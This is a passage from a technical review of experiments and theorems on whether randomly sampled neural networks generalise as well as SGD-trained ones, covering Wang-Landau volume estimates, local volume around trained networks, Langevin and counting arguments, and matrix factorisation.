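2. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A,Q)/g(A′,Q′)), using the current estimates. Otherwise keep the old weights.
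3. Multiply the estimate for the cell that the walk is now in by f, and add one to that cell's count of visits.
4. Check from time to time whether the visits are spread evenly, for example whether every cell has at least 80% of the average number. If so, reset the counts to zero and replace f with its square root.
5. Stop when f is very close to 1.

To see why this works, suppose there are only two cells, a common one with 1,000,000 settings and a rare one with 10, and that each proposal picks a setting at random. A walk that accepted every proposal would visit the rare cell about once in 100,000 steps. With the true counts in step 2, the algorithm would accept every proposed move into the rare cell but only one in 100,000 proposed moves out of it, so the walk would spend half its time in each cell.

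Step 3 pushes the estimates towards the true counts, which the algorithm isn't given. Each visit to a cell raises its estimate, which makes another visit less likely. The cells can keep getting equal numbers of visits only when the estimates have the same ratio as the true counts, in this case 100,000 to 1. While f is large, the estimates change too much at each visit to be accurate, so the algorithm first finds rough values and then refines them in smaller steps. Pakman and colleagues stopped when f had fallen to about 1.0000076, after 17 reductions. The result gives only the ratios between cells, which are all the formula for random sampling needs.

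To save time, they restricted the walk to networks with at most five training errors and test accuracy within a ten-point range around the peak. They split this range into overlapping windows, ran a separate walk in each, and exchanged networks between neighbouring walks. The longest run still took 645 hours, almost four weeks, with about 970 million steps per walk.

The accuracies that Pakman and colleagues found for their smallest network imply that guess and check would need at least 10^64 draws to fit 300 MNIST images, which is too many to run.

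Unlike independent draws, a walk through weight space could miss a group of fitting networks if that group is connected to the starting point only through networks with more than five training errors. Repeated runs are the natural way to check for this, but the four shown in the paper all use 30 training examples, which is the easiest case.

### Binary networks with up to 600 training examples

The tasks were MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with all ten classes, so guessing gives 10% accuracy. The base network had one convolutional layer followed by two fully connected ones. A deeper version added a second convolutional layer, and a wider one doubled the number of hidden units.

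Ordinary training changes weights by small amounts, which is impossible if they can only be −1 or +1. The researchers therefore used BinaryConnect, a method that keeps a continuous version of each weight for the updates but uses binary weights when the network computes its outputs. They trained both with full gradient descent, which uses the whole training set at every step, and with SGD. This table shows the base network's test accuracy on MNIST:

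| Training examples | Random sampling | Gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

The figures for random sampling are the peaks of the estimated density. The density falls so quickly on either side that almost every random draw would land close to the peak. The density also narrowed as the training set grew, so the fitting networks varied less in accuracy.

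Full gradient descent beat SGD in 16 of the 18 combinations of dataset, network and training size. The trained networks' advantage in these experiments therefore can't come from the noise of small batches.

The next table shows how many percentage points more accurate gradient descent was than random sampling.

| Dataset and network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 |
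| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 |

Every gap shrank between 30 and 300 examples. Between 300 and 600, five of the six shrank further, but the deeper network's gap on MNIST grew from 8.3 to 12.6 points. The trend is weaker for SGD, whose advantage grew slightly in three of the six cases over the same range. These increases are small compared with the variation between training runs, which was often four points or more, so they may be noise. None of the gaps had closed by 600 examples.

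Pakman and colleagues conclude that the training procedure matters most when data is scarce, and that the architecture's effect on volume becomes more important as the amount of data increases. Their conclusion fits the tighter correlation that Mingard and colleagues saw with more data, but there are two reasons to be careful with it.

A gap in accuracy measured in percentage points tends to shrink as both methods approach 100%, so comparing error rates can lead to a different conclusion. On MNIST, the base network's random solutions made 1.7 times as many mistakes as gradient descent with 30 examples, 2.0 times as many with 300 and 2.2 times as many with 600. This ratio was higher at 600 examples than at 30 for all three networks on MNIST, but it fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST. Whether gradient descent's advantage over random sampling diminished on MNIST therefore depends on whether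 we measure it by the gap in accuracy or the ratio of error rates.

The other is that some of the trained networks stopped improving. On Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent with the base network scored 76.5% with 300 examples and 76.4% with 600. With the deeper network, its score fell from 72.8% to 71.0%. More data should help, so the training may have been poorly tuned for the larger training set (the learning rate was the same throughout). About a third of the narrowing with the deeper network came from this fall in gradient descent's score.

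Unlike Peleg and Hein, who found no benefit from width in guess and check, Pakman and colleagues found that random sampling was usually one to two points more accurate with the wider network. They attribute their different result to the particular networks and datasets. They chose binary weights because these make the density easier to estimate, but emphasise that such weights differ from the continuous weights of ordinary networks.

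### Molecular dynamics and the "high-entropy advantage"

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, measured volumes in networks with continuous weights. They treated each weight as the position of an atom and the training loss as the energy of the system. The entropy is the logarithm of the volume of weight space that has a given training loss and test performance. In 2022, *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* applied the same idea to one small network and also found that entropy favours generalisation.

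For their smallest networks, they used the Wang-Landau algorithm and changed one weight at a time. This is too slow for networks with thousands of weights, so there they used a version based on molecular dynamics, which simulates how atoms move under forces. This version moves all the weights at once, and the current entropy estimate contributes to the forces, pushing the system away from states it has already visited often.

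Forces can be calculated only for quantities that change smoothly, and test accuracy changes in jumps, so the researchers replaced accuracy with a smooth approximation. After the early part of the simulation, the approximation stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the real value. They also limited the size of the weights, because the volume would otherwise be infinite.

They then compared the typical network at each training loss with the average SGD-trained network at the same loss. The typical network is one whose test performance is the most common by volume in weight space.

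| Task | Training examples | Weights | Typical network compared with SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points on two spirals, two classes | 40 | 116 in the smallest network | Much more accurate in all eight experiments |
| MNIST, ten classes | 250 | 362 | About 76% accurate, against 68% |
| House prices | 730 | 6,661 | Lower test error |
| CIFAR-10, deer or frog | 2,500 | 43,604 | More accurate |
| An electronic property of polymers | About 450 | 38,501 | Slightly better or about equal |

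In the polymer task, a pretrained language model turned each chemical formula into a list of numbers, and only the weights of the small network that took these numbers as input could vary.

Yang and colleagues call this pattern the high-entropy advantage. The volume hypothesis would hold even if typical low-loss networks only generalised about as well as trained ones, but in most of these tasks they generalised better. By this measure, SGD's own bias slightly harmed generalisation. *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026), the journal version in *npj Artificial Intelligence*, reports the same main finding.

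The group checked the MNIST result with an ordinary molecular dynamics simulation, without the Wang-Landau correction. A system simulated at a fixed low temperature should slowly drift towards its typical states. As the simulation ran, test accuracy rose towards 76%. The training loss was also falling, which could have explained the improvement, so the researchers compared only moments when the loss was between 0.04 and 0.041. Accuracy still rose over time, which supports the claim that more typical networks at that loss are more accurate. But the MNIST test set had only 250 images, so the eight-point advantage amounts to 20 images.

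The typical networks' advantage faded in wide networks. In a separate task, predicting a number at each point of a spiral pattern from 250 examples, the researchers varied the width of two hidden layers from 30 to 1,000 units. Training used Adam in this task because SGD did much worse. The typical networks were clearly better at 30 units, but the difference had disappeared at 1,000, where the network had just over a million weights. The advantage also almost vanished at 100 units for house prices and was gone at 50 for the polymers. On MNIST, it was largest in the narrowest network.

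In the wide networks, typical solutions and trained ones became about equally good, so these networks do not contradict the volume hypothesis. This result is closer to what Mingard and colleagues found when they compared wide networks with the NNGP.

Typical and trained networks can also differ even when their test accuracy is equal. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) used the same kind of sampling on modular arithmetic, and compared high-entropy networks with networks trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam. Both had learned to generalise. When the networks then had to memorise new, noisy data, the high-entropy networks kept about 95% test accuracy on the original task, while the AdamW networks dropped to about 75%.

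### Whether sample size explains the disagreement

Peleg and Hein found that random networks generalise much worse than trained ones, but Yang and colleagues found that random networks often generalise better. Pakman and colleagues propose that the amount of training data explains the difference. Peleg and Hein's main experiments used at most 32 training examples, whereas Pakman and colleagues place Yang and colleagues' experiments in a "high sample regime". Pakman and colleagues' own experiments, with 30 to 600 examples, would then cover the range between the two.

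The sizes of the training sets don't support this explanation. The spiral classification task had only 40 examples, close to Peleg and Hein's upper limit, and typical networks still beat SGD by a large margin. On MNIST, Yang and colleagues used 250 images and found that typical networks were eight points more accurate than SGD, while Pakman and colleagues used 300 images of the same ten digits and found them 6.5 to 14.9 points less accurate, depending on the architecture. The 50 extra images cannot plausibly account for this reversal.

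A more likely explanation is that the two groups used different definitions of fitting the training data. Pakman and colleagues, like Peleg and Hein, included every network without training errors. Yang and colleagues compared networks at the same training loss, and the advantage they found was clearest when the loss was low. With ten classes, a network can label every training example correctly and still have a cross-entropy loss of almost 2.3, if it gives each correct label only slightly more probability than the others, whereas the MNIST comparison used a loss of about 0.04.

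Networks that only just fit the data take up most of the fitting volume. In Yang and colleagues' MNIST experiment, the accuracy of the typical network kept rising until the loss fell to about 0.02. A method that samples from all networks without training errors will therefore mostly return higher-loss, less accurate ones. Chiang and colleagues grouped networks into bins by loss, and comparing networks at the same loss hides this difference.

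Matching the loss can't be the whole explanation, because Peleg and Hein still found an advantage for SGD among networks with similar normalised losses. Network size probably matters too. Yang and colleagues' MNIST network had 1.4 weights per training example, while Pakman and colleagues' base network had about 250. Since the high-entropy advantage shrinks as networks get wider, we expect it to be small or absent in the larger network. Pakman and colleagues' binary weights could also have contributed.

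Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by estimating the volumes for a single continuous-weight network at several training set sizes. At each size, they would report the typical accuracy for all networks without training errors and for those with a low loss. If sample size is the main factor, the gap under the first condition should close as data is added. If the loss is what matters, typical accuracy should differ between the two conditions at every size.

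### The volume around one trained network

Other researchers have measured the volume immediately around a particular trained network. Measuring this local volume takes far less computation because it starts from a network that already fits the training data.

In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang and colleagues moved away from a trained network in a random direction until its training loss rose above a cutoff, and recorded the distance r. They repeated this in up to 3,000 directions. If the network has n weights, the volume of the region is

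V = (volume of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions) × (average of r^n)

Because r is raised to the power n, a small change in distance changes the volume enormously. For a network with 10,000 weights, a region that extends 1% further in every direction has about 10^43 times the volume.

For comparison, the researchers "poisoned" the training of some networks by adding examples with wrong labels. These networks fitted the original training set but generalised badly. On a simple spiral-shaped dataset and on photographs of house numbers, the regions around poisoned networks were much smaller in volume than those around normally trained ones. If ordinary training tends to end in larger regions, this would explain why it doesn't find such networks.

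A serious weakness of the estimate is that the average of r^n depends almost entirely on the longest distances. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights, and one direction in a million extends 3% further than the rest. Those rare directions would contain about seven million times as much volume as all the others combined, but a sample of 3,000 directions would almost certainly miss them.

Scherlis and Belrose report in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* that, for real networks, this method usually gives an estimate millions of orders of magnitude too small. They reduce the error by sampling directions along which the loss changes slowly more often, then correcting for that bias. Large overestimates are unlikely with this kind of sampling, so when two versions of the method disagree, the larger estimate is usually the better one.

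They also changed the region they measure, requiring outputs close to those of the trained network rather than a low training loss. They weight this region by the distribution of starting weights because its ordinary volume can be infinite. For example, if a pixel is blank in every image, the weights attached to it can take any value without affecting the outputs.

With this weighting, the local volume is the probability that a randomly initialised network would land in the region. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimated this probability at about 1 in 10^360,000,000, or roughly 1 in 10^12 per weight. They also found that overfitted networks had smaller local volumes than networks that generalised well, and that a language model's local volume fell as it trained. They interpret a small volume as a sign of complexity, since it takes more information to specify a small region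 than a large one.

### How local volume changes with more data

The poisoning experiments compare good solutions with artificially bad ones. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, compared the solutions that training normally finds with even better ones, which they obtained by training on more data. They measured the volume around each network using only the loss on a small training set.

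On MNIST, a network trained on just 60 images had a test accuracy of about 68%, while a network of the same design trained on all 60,000 reached about 98%. Both networks fit the 60 images, so training on those images could in principle have found either. The region of weight space around the less accurate network was much larger. The same was true on CIFAR-10 and two other image datasets, and at every training size the researchers tested.

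Training tended to find solutions with a large local volume, which supports half of the usual argument about volume. But those solutions didn't generalise best, which undermines the other half, and on small training sets they generalised poorly. The best solutions were in small regions, where training was unlikely to find them.

When Fan and colleagues added training examples, the region around almost every solution shrank. A network trained on only a few examples soon made errors on the new ones, which pushed its loss above the cutoff and reduced its volume to zero. The largest remaining solutions were then those from larger training sets.

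On images, the region around the trained network shrank as a power law as the training data grew. The longest distance from the network to the edge of its region was proportional to D^α, where D is the number of training examples. The exponent α was about −0.18 for a fully connected network on MNIST, so ten times as much data reduced this distance by about a third. For a convolutional network, α was −0.09, a reduction of about 18%. The region tended to shrink less for networks that did better with little data.

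Whether a larger local volume indicates better generalisation therefore depends on what caused the difference in volume. When Fan and colleagues kept the training set fixed and varied the batch size, or used a training method designed to find flat regions, the solutions with larger volumes were more accurate. Training on more correctly labelled data instead produced solutions that were more accurate but had smaller volumes. Adding mislabelled data reduced the volume more than adding the same amount of correctly labelled data, so a small volume alone could indicate either a very good solution or a very bad one.

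The measurements use only 500 random directions, and the researchers acknowledge that the method underestimates volumes. They argue that the differences in volume on image tasks are much larger than the errors, and the order of the volumes stayed the same with as few as 50 directions. On the spiral-shaped data and modular arithmetic, the differences were about as large as the variation between repeated runs. On these tasks, with enough data, training sometimes found a solution that occupied a smaller region than a solution found with a larger training set.

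### Why local volume differs from total volume

The chance that random sampling finds a given kind of solution depends on the total volume of all the regions that contain it, so solutions in small regions can still dominate if there are enough of those regions. Suppose a network has one wide region with a volume of 1,000,000, where it generalises well, and a billion narrow regions with a volume of 1 each, where it generalises badly. The wide region is a million times larger than any other, but a random sample from these regions would land in it only about 0.1% of the time.

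Something like this happens in certain simplified networks. *Unveiling the structure of wide flat minima in neural networks* (2021) describes models in which wide solutions generalise well but are exponentially rare compared with narrow ones. Simple training algorithms can still find the wide solutions. *Entropic gradient descent algorithms and wide flat minima* (2020) found that a measure of local volume predicted generalisation well in both shallow and modern deep networks. In the simplified models, local volume would help to explain which solutions training finds, but the volume hypothesis as Pakman and colleagues define it would be false.

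Local measurements leave out exact copies of the same network. If we reorder the units in a hidden layer and move their weights with them, the network computes the same function from a different point in weight space. A layer with 1,024 units can be reordered in about 10^2640 ways. The figure for Pythia 31M is therefore the probability of landing near one particular set of weights, and the probability of drawing any network with the same behaviour must be higher. Reordering multiplies the volumes of good and bad solutions in the same way, so it doesn't favour either. The number of different solutions of each kind could favour one of them, but local measurements can't count those solutions.

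The distinction between local and total volume may also explain two apparently conflicting findings about grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but starts to generalise only much later. Fan and colleagues trained a network on modular arithmetic for 5,000 passes and found that its local volume fell steadily while its test accuracy rose. Yet *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* associates generalisation with high entropy, and attributes the delay to optimisers that reduce the loss too quickly and trap the network in solutions that generalise badly. Both could be right if each generalising solution occupies a small region but there are very many of them. To test this, researchers would need to measure both volumes in the same network.

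## What has been proved

Two kinds of theorem are relevant to these experiments. The first shows that gradient descent returns each setting of the weights with the same probability as the posterior. For the networks in the experiments, this would imply identical error rates on every test example and fully explain the correlation between P_SGD and P_B, but it has been proved only for far simpler models. The second kind covers deep networks, but only when they are randomly sampled rather than trained with SGD. It shows that the sampled networks are accurate when the target is simple enough.

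### Linear regression, where training samples exactly

A linear model multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a model has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and a single training example that it fits when w₁ + w₂ = 2. Gradient descent on the squared error starts at w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = −0.3. Both weights affect the output equally, so every step changes them by the same amount. Training adds 0.9 to each weight and ends at w₁ = 1.4 and w₂ = 0.6. The difference between the weights stays at 0.8 throughout.

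If the starting weights are drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, their sum and difference are independent. Conditioning on w₁ + w₂ = 2 therefore fixes the sum without changing the distribution of the difference. Gradient descent changes the sum to 2 and leaves the difference alone, so the trained weights are an exact draw from the posterior.

The same argument works for any number of weights. Let w be the list of weights, y the list of training labels, and Φ the table of features, with one row per training example. The model fits when Φw = y. The gradient is always a weighted sum of the rows of Φ, so training moves the weights only in directions that affect some training output. If the rows are independent and training converges to a perfect fit, it ends at

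w = w₀ + Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)^-1 (y − Φw₀)

where w₀ is the starting point and Φᵀ is Φ with its rows and columns exchanged. When the entries of w₀ are independent Gaussians with equal variance, this is exactly the distribution of w₀ conditioned on Φw₀ = y. Small batches don't change the result, because the gradient from each batch is also a weighted sum of rows.

Matthews and colleagues described this "sample-then-optimise" method for linear models in 2017, according to *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024). A version for noisy labels adds random noise to each label and penalises weights for moving away from w₀. The weights that minimise the total loss, including this penalty, are again an exact posterior sample, as *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) explains.

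The match depends on the starting distribution. If w₂ starts with variance 4 instead of 1, gradient descent still does not change the difference w₁ − w₂, so it has mean 0 and variance 5. In the posterior, the more variable weight accounts for more of the required change, so the difference has mean −1.2 and variance 3.2. Optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step size separately for each weight, can also break the match.

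A neural network's output is linear in the weights of its last layer, though not in all its weights, so the theorem covers a network whose earlier layers stay at their random values. At infinite width, training only the last layer gives exact samples from the NNGP posterior, while training every layer gives the NTK distribution. Even in the linear case, the theorem applies to the squared-error posterior and not to P_B itself.

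### The Langevin argument

In the linear proof, all the randomness comes from the starting weights, and training preserves part of it. The Langevin argument instead relies on random noise during training, and training has to run long enough that the weights no longer depend on their starting values.

Let ω stand for the weights and C for the cost, which is the sum of the training losses plus a penalty on large weights that represents the prior. A Langevin process moves the weights downhill on C while adding Gaussian noise:

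dω/dt = −dC/dω + noise

Here t is time, T is the temperature, and the noise has variance 2T per unit of time in every direction. In the long run, the probability density of the weights becomes proportional to exp(−C/T), which is the ordinary Bayesian posterior when T = 1.

With one weight ω, we can see why by balancing two flows. Where the probability density is ρ, the gradient carries probability downhill at a rate of ρ × dC/dω, and the noise spreads it from denser regions to sparser ones at a rate of −T × dρ/dω. Once the density stops changing, the flows cancel, so T × dρ/dω = −ρ × dC/dω, whose solution is ρ = a constant times exp(−C/T).

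Smith and Le (2017) point out in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* that a Langevin process at T = 1 ends in the basin around a given minimum with probability equal to that basin's share of the posterior. If SGD behaved the same way, it would favour basins with a large volume of well-fitting weights.

SGD is noisy because it estimates the gradient from a batch of B training examples instead of all N. Smith and Le calculate that the strength of this noise is g = learning rate × (N/B − 1). With 1,000 examples, batches of 30 and a learning rate of 1, g is about 32. They trained a network with 800 hidden units on MNIST and found that test accuracy peaked at an intermediate batch size. The best batch size was proportional to the learning rate over two orders of magnitude, as we would expect if accuracy depends on g. This is good evidence that the strength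 of the noise matters, but it doesn't show that the distribution of networks SGD finds is the posterior.

SGD would sample from the posterior only if its noise were equally strong in every direction and at every point in weight space. Smith and Le acknowledge that the noise varies with both. Suppose the loss has 100 times more curvature in one direction than in another, so the posterior variance in that direction is 100 times smaller. If the noise variance there is also 100 times larger, SGD spreads out equally in both directions. Where the loss is completely flat, all weights have the same posterior density, but SGD can still spend more time where the noise is weaker.

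SGD differs more from a Langevin process as a network fits its training examples more closely, because the gradients of individual examples shrink and SGD's noise shrinks with them. At zero loss, the gradient and the noise both vanish and SGD stops, while a Langevin process would keep moving among the weights that fit the data.

The argument also describes the distribution after a very long time, but Mingard and colleagues usually stopped training at the first pass without errors. Peleg and Hein greatly improved SGD's accuracy just by rescaling the starting weights, so their trained networks clearly still depended on those weights. Many training runs, including Smith and Le's main experiments, use no penalty on large weights, so C contains no prior.

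The assumption that the noise is Gaussian seems less of a problem. Smith and Le looked at the gradient of one randomly chosen weight just after initialisation. Its distribution had two peaks across single examples, but one peak and only a slight skew across batches of 30.

In *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017) keep the learning rate constant and choose SGD's settings so that its long-run distribution approximates the posterior. They contrast this with Monte Carlo methods, whose long-run distribution is exact but which explore more slowly. Smith and Le note that this analysis of SGD holds only near a local minimum, where the noise stays roughly constant. It can describe how SGD spreads out within one basin, but not how often SGD reaches each basin from a random start.

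### A counting argument for random sampling

The theorems about random sampling rest on a short argument, which assumes that a fixed target function gives every input its correct label and that the training and test inputs come independently from the same source. There are n training examples, and p is the probability that a network with random weights agrees with the target on every input. A network is called bad if its error rate is above some level e.

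1. A network that agrees with the target fits every possible training set, so the probability that a random network fits, P(S), is at least p.
2. A bad network labels a random training example correctly with probability below 1 − e. It fits all n examples with probability below (1 − e)^n, which is at most exp(−en).
3. On average over training sets, the probability that a random network is both bad and fits is therefore at most exp(−en).
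4. The posterior probability of a bad network is the probability in step 3 divided by P(S). Since P(S) is at least p, its average is at most exp(−en)/p.

For example, let p be one in a million and e be 5%. To keep the chance of drawing a bad network below 5%, we need exp(−0.05n) × 1,000,000 to be at most 0.05, and 337 examples are enough. This number grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, so making the target ten times less likely adds about 46 examples. Even with p = 10^-1000, about 46,000 examples would be enough.

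Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, reach a similar bound by analysing guess and check. The method would need 1/p draws on average to hit the target itself, so on average it stops within that many. In effect, it chooses from a list of about 1/p functions fixed before it sees the data. With a million functions on the list, a bad one is unlikely to fit several hundred examples by luck. Their bound has slightly larger constants and requires 498 examples in the case above.

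The result also proves a form of the volume hypothesis. With 397 examples, the average posterior probability of a bad network falls below 0.25%, so for at least 95% of training sets, bad networks make up at most 5% of the volume of networks that fit the data.

The guarantee would extend to SGD even if SGD followed the posterior only roughly. If SGD never returned any function more than a million times as often as random sampling does, its chance of returning a bad network would be at most a million times larger, and 613 examples would be enough to offset that increase. Agreement within a factor of ten would be more than close enough, if it held for all functions and not just the common ones.

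None of these papers proves such a limit for SGD. Buzaglo and colleagues observe that an algorithm that generalises badly must often end up in an exponentially small part of the fitting region, but they leave open when practical algorithms do so. Liu and colleagues showed that SGD can be made to end up there by first training the network on randomly labelled data.

### Hiding a small network inside a large one

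The counting argument is useful only if p, the probability that a randomly sampled network computes the target, is not too small. In a network with millions of weights, the probability of drawing any one setting is negligible, so p is large enough only if many settings compute the target. Buzaglo and colleagues prove that many do if a much smaller "teacher" network can compute the target.

The proof first assumes that each weight takes one of Q values, including zero, with equal probability. The "student" is a large network with d₀ inputs, one hidden layer of d₁ units and one output. The "teacher" has the same form but only d₁* hidden units. The student computes the same function as the teacher if d₁* of its hidden units have the teacher's weights and its other hidden units have outgoing weights of zero. The incoming weights of those other units can then take any value, because they don't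 affect the output.

This construction fixes d₀ × d₁* incoming weights and d₁ outgoing ones, so p is at least Q^−(d₀d₁* + d₁).

If the networks have 20 inputs, the teacher has 3 hidden units and the student has 1,000, fixing only 1,060 of the student's 21,000 weights is enough to make it reproduce the teacher. With four possible values for each weight, the counting argument needs about 29,000 examples for 5% error. A standard bound that counts every possible student network would need about 582,000. Both numbers are upper bounds, so a random network may need fewer examples.

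In deeper networks, each copied unit must also ignore the extra units in the layer before it, which fixes more weights. Buzaglo and colleagues reduce this cost by giving every unit a scale factor that multiplies its weighted sum of inputs. Setting the factor to zero switches off an extra unit, as long as the activation function returns zero at zero. For a network with L layers, the bound becomes

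−log p ≤ [sum over layers of (d*_l × d*_(l−1) + 2d_l)] × log Q

where d_l and d*_l are the numbers of units in layer l of the student and the teacher. The first term is roughly the teacher's size, and the second grows only in proportion to the student's width. Random sampling therefore adapts to the smaller network without anyone telling it how small that network is.

We don't know whether real image tasks have suitable teachers. Buzaglo and colleagues used the size of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to calculate how small a teacher would have to be. For a bound of 30% error with ResNet18, the teacher could have one-eighth as many channels per layer as ResNet18, or about 241,000 weights. For 25% error with ResNet50, it could have one-twentieth as many as ResNet50, or about 159,000 weights. They stress that they can't check whether these teachers exist, because ordinary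 training might fail to find one even if one existed. No network has zero test error even on MNIST, but their method also extends to teachers that make some errors.

### Fitting wrong labels

A small teacher can't fit a training set that contains mislabelled examples. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) solves this by attaching a second small network that memorises the mistakes.

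The networks in this paper have binary inputs, binary weights and units that output 0 or 1. One part of the constructed network computes the target. A second part outputs 1 on the training inputs with wrong labels and 0 on the others, and two further layers reverse the first part's answer whenever the second outputs 1. If a fraction q of the labels is wrong, the second part needs about n × H(q) weights, where

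H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

is the binary entropy, the minimum number of bits per example for recording which labels are wrong. At q = 10%, H(q) is 0.469, so memorising the mistakes among 10,000 labels takes roughly 4,690 binary weights.

Ignoring smaller terms, this makes P(S) at least 2^(−nH(q)). A function with error e on noisy labels fits n of them with probability (1 − e)^n. By the counting argument, such functions become negligible in the posterior once 1 − e is smaller than 2^(−H(q)). At 10% noise, this limits the error to 27.8%, even if the mistakes follow a pattern.

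Harel and colleagues show that if the label mistakes are independent of the inputs, the random network's average error on noisy labels approaches 2q(1 − q), where q is the fraction of labels that are wrong. When 10% are wrong, this error is 18%, while the best possible is 10%. An 18% error on the noisy labels corresponds to a 10% error on the correct ones, so the random network is wrong on new inputs about as often as its training labels were. Researchers call this tempered overfitting, because fitting the wrong labels harms predictions without ruining them.

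The theorem requires at least 16 layers, with widths that grow faster than n^(3/4). It is informative only when the total number of units is much smaller than n. Sixteen layers of n^(3/4) units add up to fewer than n only if n is above 65,536, and logarithmic factors raise that threshold.

### Deep networks with continuous weights

With continuous weights, a randomly sampled network has zero probability of copying a teacher exactly. Buzaglo and colleagues still proved a bound for networks with one hidden layer by assuming that the training inputs are at least a minimum angle from the teacher's boundaries. But on Gaussian inputs that angle was close to the limit of numerical precision, so the bound was no better than the one for quantised weights.

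Madhow and Wang later extended the approach to ReLU networks of any depth. Let W and D be the width and depth of the large network, and w and d those of a small network that closely approximates the target. The large network's weights are uniform between −M and M. It fits the n training examples if every output is within a tolerance τ of its label, and it makes an error on a new input if it misses by more than τ. With high probability, the error rate of a random fitting network is at most of order

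wdWD / n

up to logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the numbers of inputs and outputs.

The construction, called a deep lift, lets each weight copied from the small network vary within a short interval around its original value. It keeps the weights from the copy into the extra units within a narrow range and makes those units' biases strongly negative, so that their ReLUs output zero. The weights leading out of the extra units can then take any value. The construction restricts only about wWD of the large network's W²D weights.

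The remaining factor, d, comes from how tight those restrictions must be. The effect of a small change to a weight in an early layer can grow exponentially as it passes through later layers, so the intervals may have to shrink exponentially with d. The logarithm of their width then contributes a factor of about d to the bound. Madhow and Wang prove better rates for small networks that are less sensitive to such changes.

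Suppose the large network has width 1,000 and depth 10, and the small one has width 5 and depth 3. Then wdWD is 150,000, while the large network has about 10 million weights. Even without the constant and the logarithms, the bound is uninformative until n exceeds 150,000.

The theorem also covers corrupted labels. If an adversary changes m of the training labels by a limited amount, the error against the true function is at most of order W(wD + m)d/n. The proof adds a network that produces a narrow spike at each corrupted example, memorising about m/D of them per layer. When a constant share of the labels is corrupted, the bound is at least of order W times that share, so at width 1,000 it is uninformative unless fewer than one label in 1,000 is wrong. Harel and colleagues' bound is much tighter, but holds only for binary weights.

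Madhow and Wang prove similar rates for classification, where a network fits if its largest output is always for the correct class. The same condition defines P_B, so their results apply to the posterior in the sampling experiments, provided a small enough network can produce the labels.

None of these bounds identifies which examples a network gets wrong. SGD-trained and randomly sampled networks could satisfy the same bound yet have no mistakes in common. The theorems could explain why both kinds of network generalise, but not why the same images are hard for both.

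### Matrix factorisation, where random sampling can fail

Alexander and colleagues proved that random sampling can also be much less accurate than gradient descent. In their problem, the learner must reconstruct a hidden matrix, a grid of numbers, from fewer measurements than the matrix has entries. Each measurement is the sum of the hidden matrix's entries after each is multiplied by the matching entry of a known matrix. Reconstruction can be possible because the hidden matrix has low rank, meaning that all its rows are combinations of a few basic rows. For example, a 5-by-5 matrix of rank one has 25 entries but only 9 free numbers, so 15 measurements can be enough to determine it.

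The network's estimate is a product of several matrices. The number of matrices is the depth, and their inner dimension is the width, k. An activation function may act on each entry between multiplications. The test uses only measurements perpendicular to all the training ones, so fitting the training data does not by itself determine any of the answers. Success depends entirely on which fitting matrix the method tends to produce.

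The first theorem covers networks whose activation changes sign when its input does, such as a linear function or tanh, and whose random weights are scaled by width in the usual way. As the width k grows, the probability of a low test loss for a randomly sampled network that fits the training data approaches the probability for one sampled without using the data. With Gaussian weights, the difference between the two probabilities shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k.

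As the width k grows, the entries of the product approach independent Gaussian numbers. In the limit, test measurements perpendicular to the training ones are independent of them, so conditioning on the training data doesn't change their distribution, and wide random networks aren't biased toward low rank.

Soltanolkotabi and colleagues had proved that gradient descent can succeed on the same problem. It recovers the hidden matrix when the activation is linear, the depth is two and the starting weights are very small. Their theorem also requires the measurements to roughly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix, a condition called the restricted isometry property. The probability of success approaches 1 as the width grows. Alexander and colleagues believe that combining the two results gives the first proof that guess and check can generalise worse than gradient descent. The two results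 also show that a small change to the model can break the exact match found for linear regression, because this network is still linear in its input and differs from linear regression only in multiplying two weight matrices.

The second theorem concerns depth. It assumes linear activation, a hidden matrix with rank one and size one, and measurements with the restricted isometry property. The weights are Gaussian, rescaled so that the product of the weight matrices also has size one. Given that a randomly sampled network's training loss is below a chosen threshold, its test loss is at most a constant times that threshold, except with a probability that shrinks at least as fast as 1/depth. With a low threshold and enough layers, random sampling recovers the hidden matrix almost perfectly.

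A product of many random matrices is nearly rank one, because each multiplication stretches some directions more than others and the differences compound. If each layer stretches one direction 20% more than the next most stretched direction, then after 20 layers it has been stretched about 38 times as much. A deep random network therefore tends to produce a nearly rank-one matrix even without any measurements, and the measurements only have to determine which one.

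Alexander and colleagues tested both trends on 5-by-5 matrices of rank one, with 15 measurements and eight trials per setting. At depth two, guess and check got worse as width increased, until it was no better than ignoring the data. At width five, it improved as depth increased to ten, approaching gradient descent's performance. Gradient descent did well throughout with linear and tanh activations, and somewhat less well with leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero.

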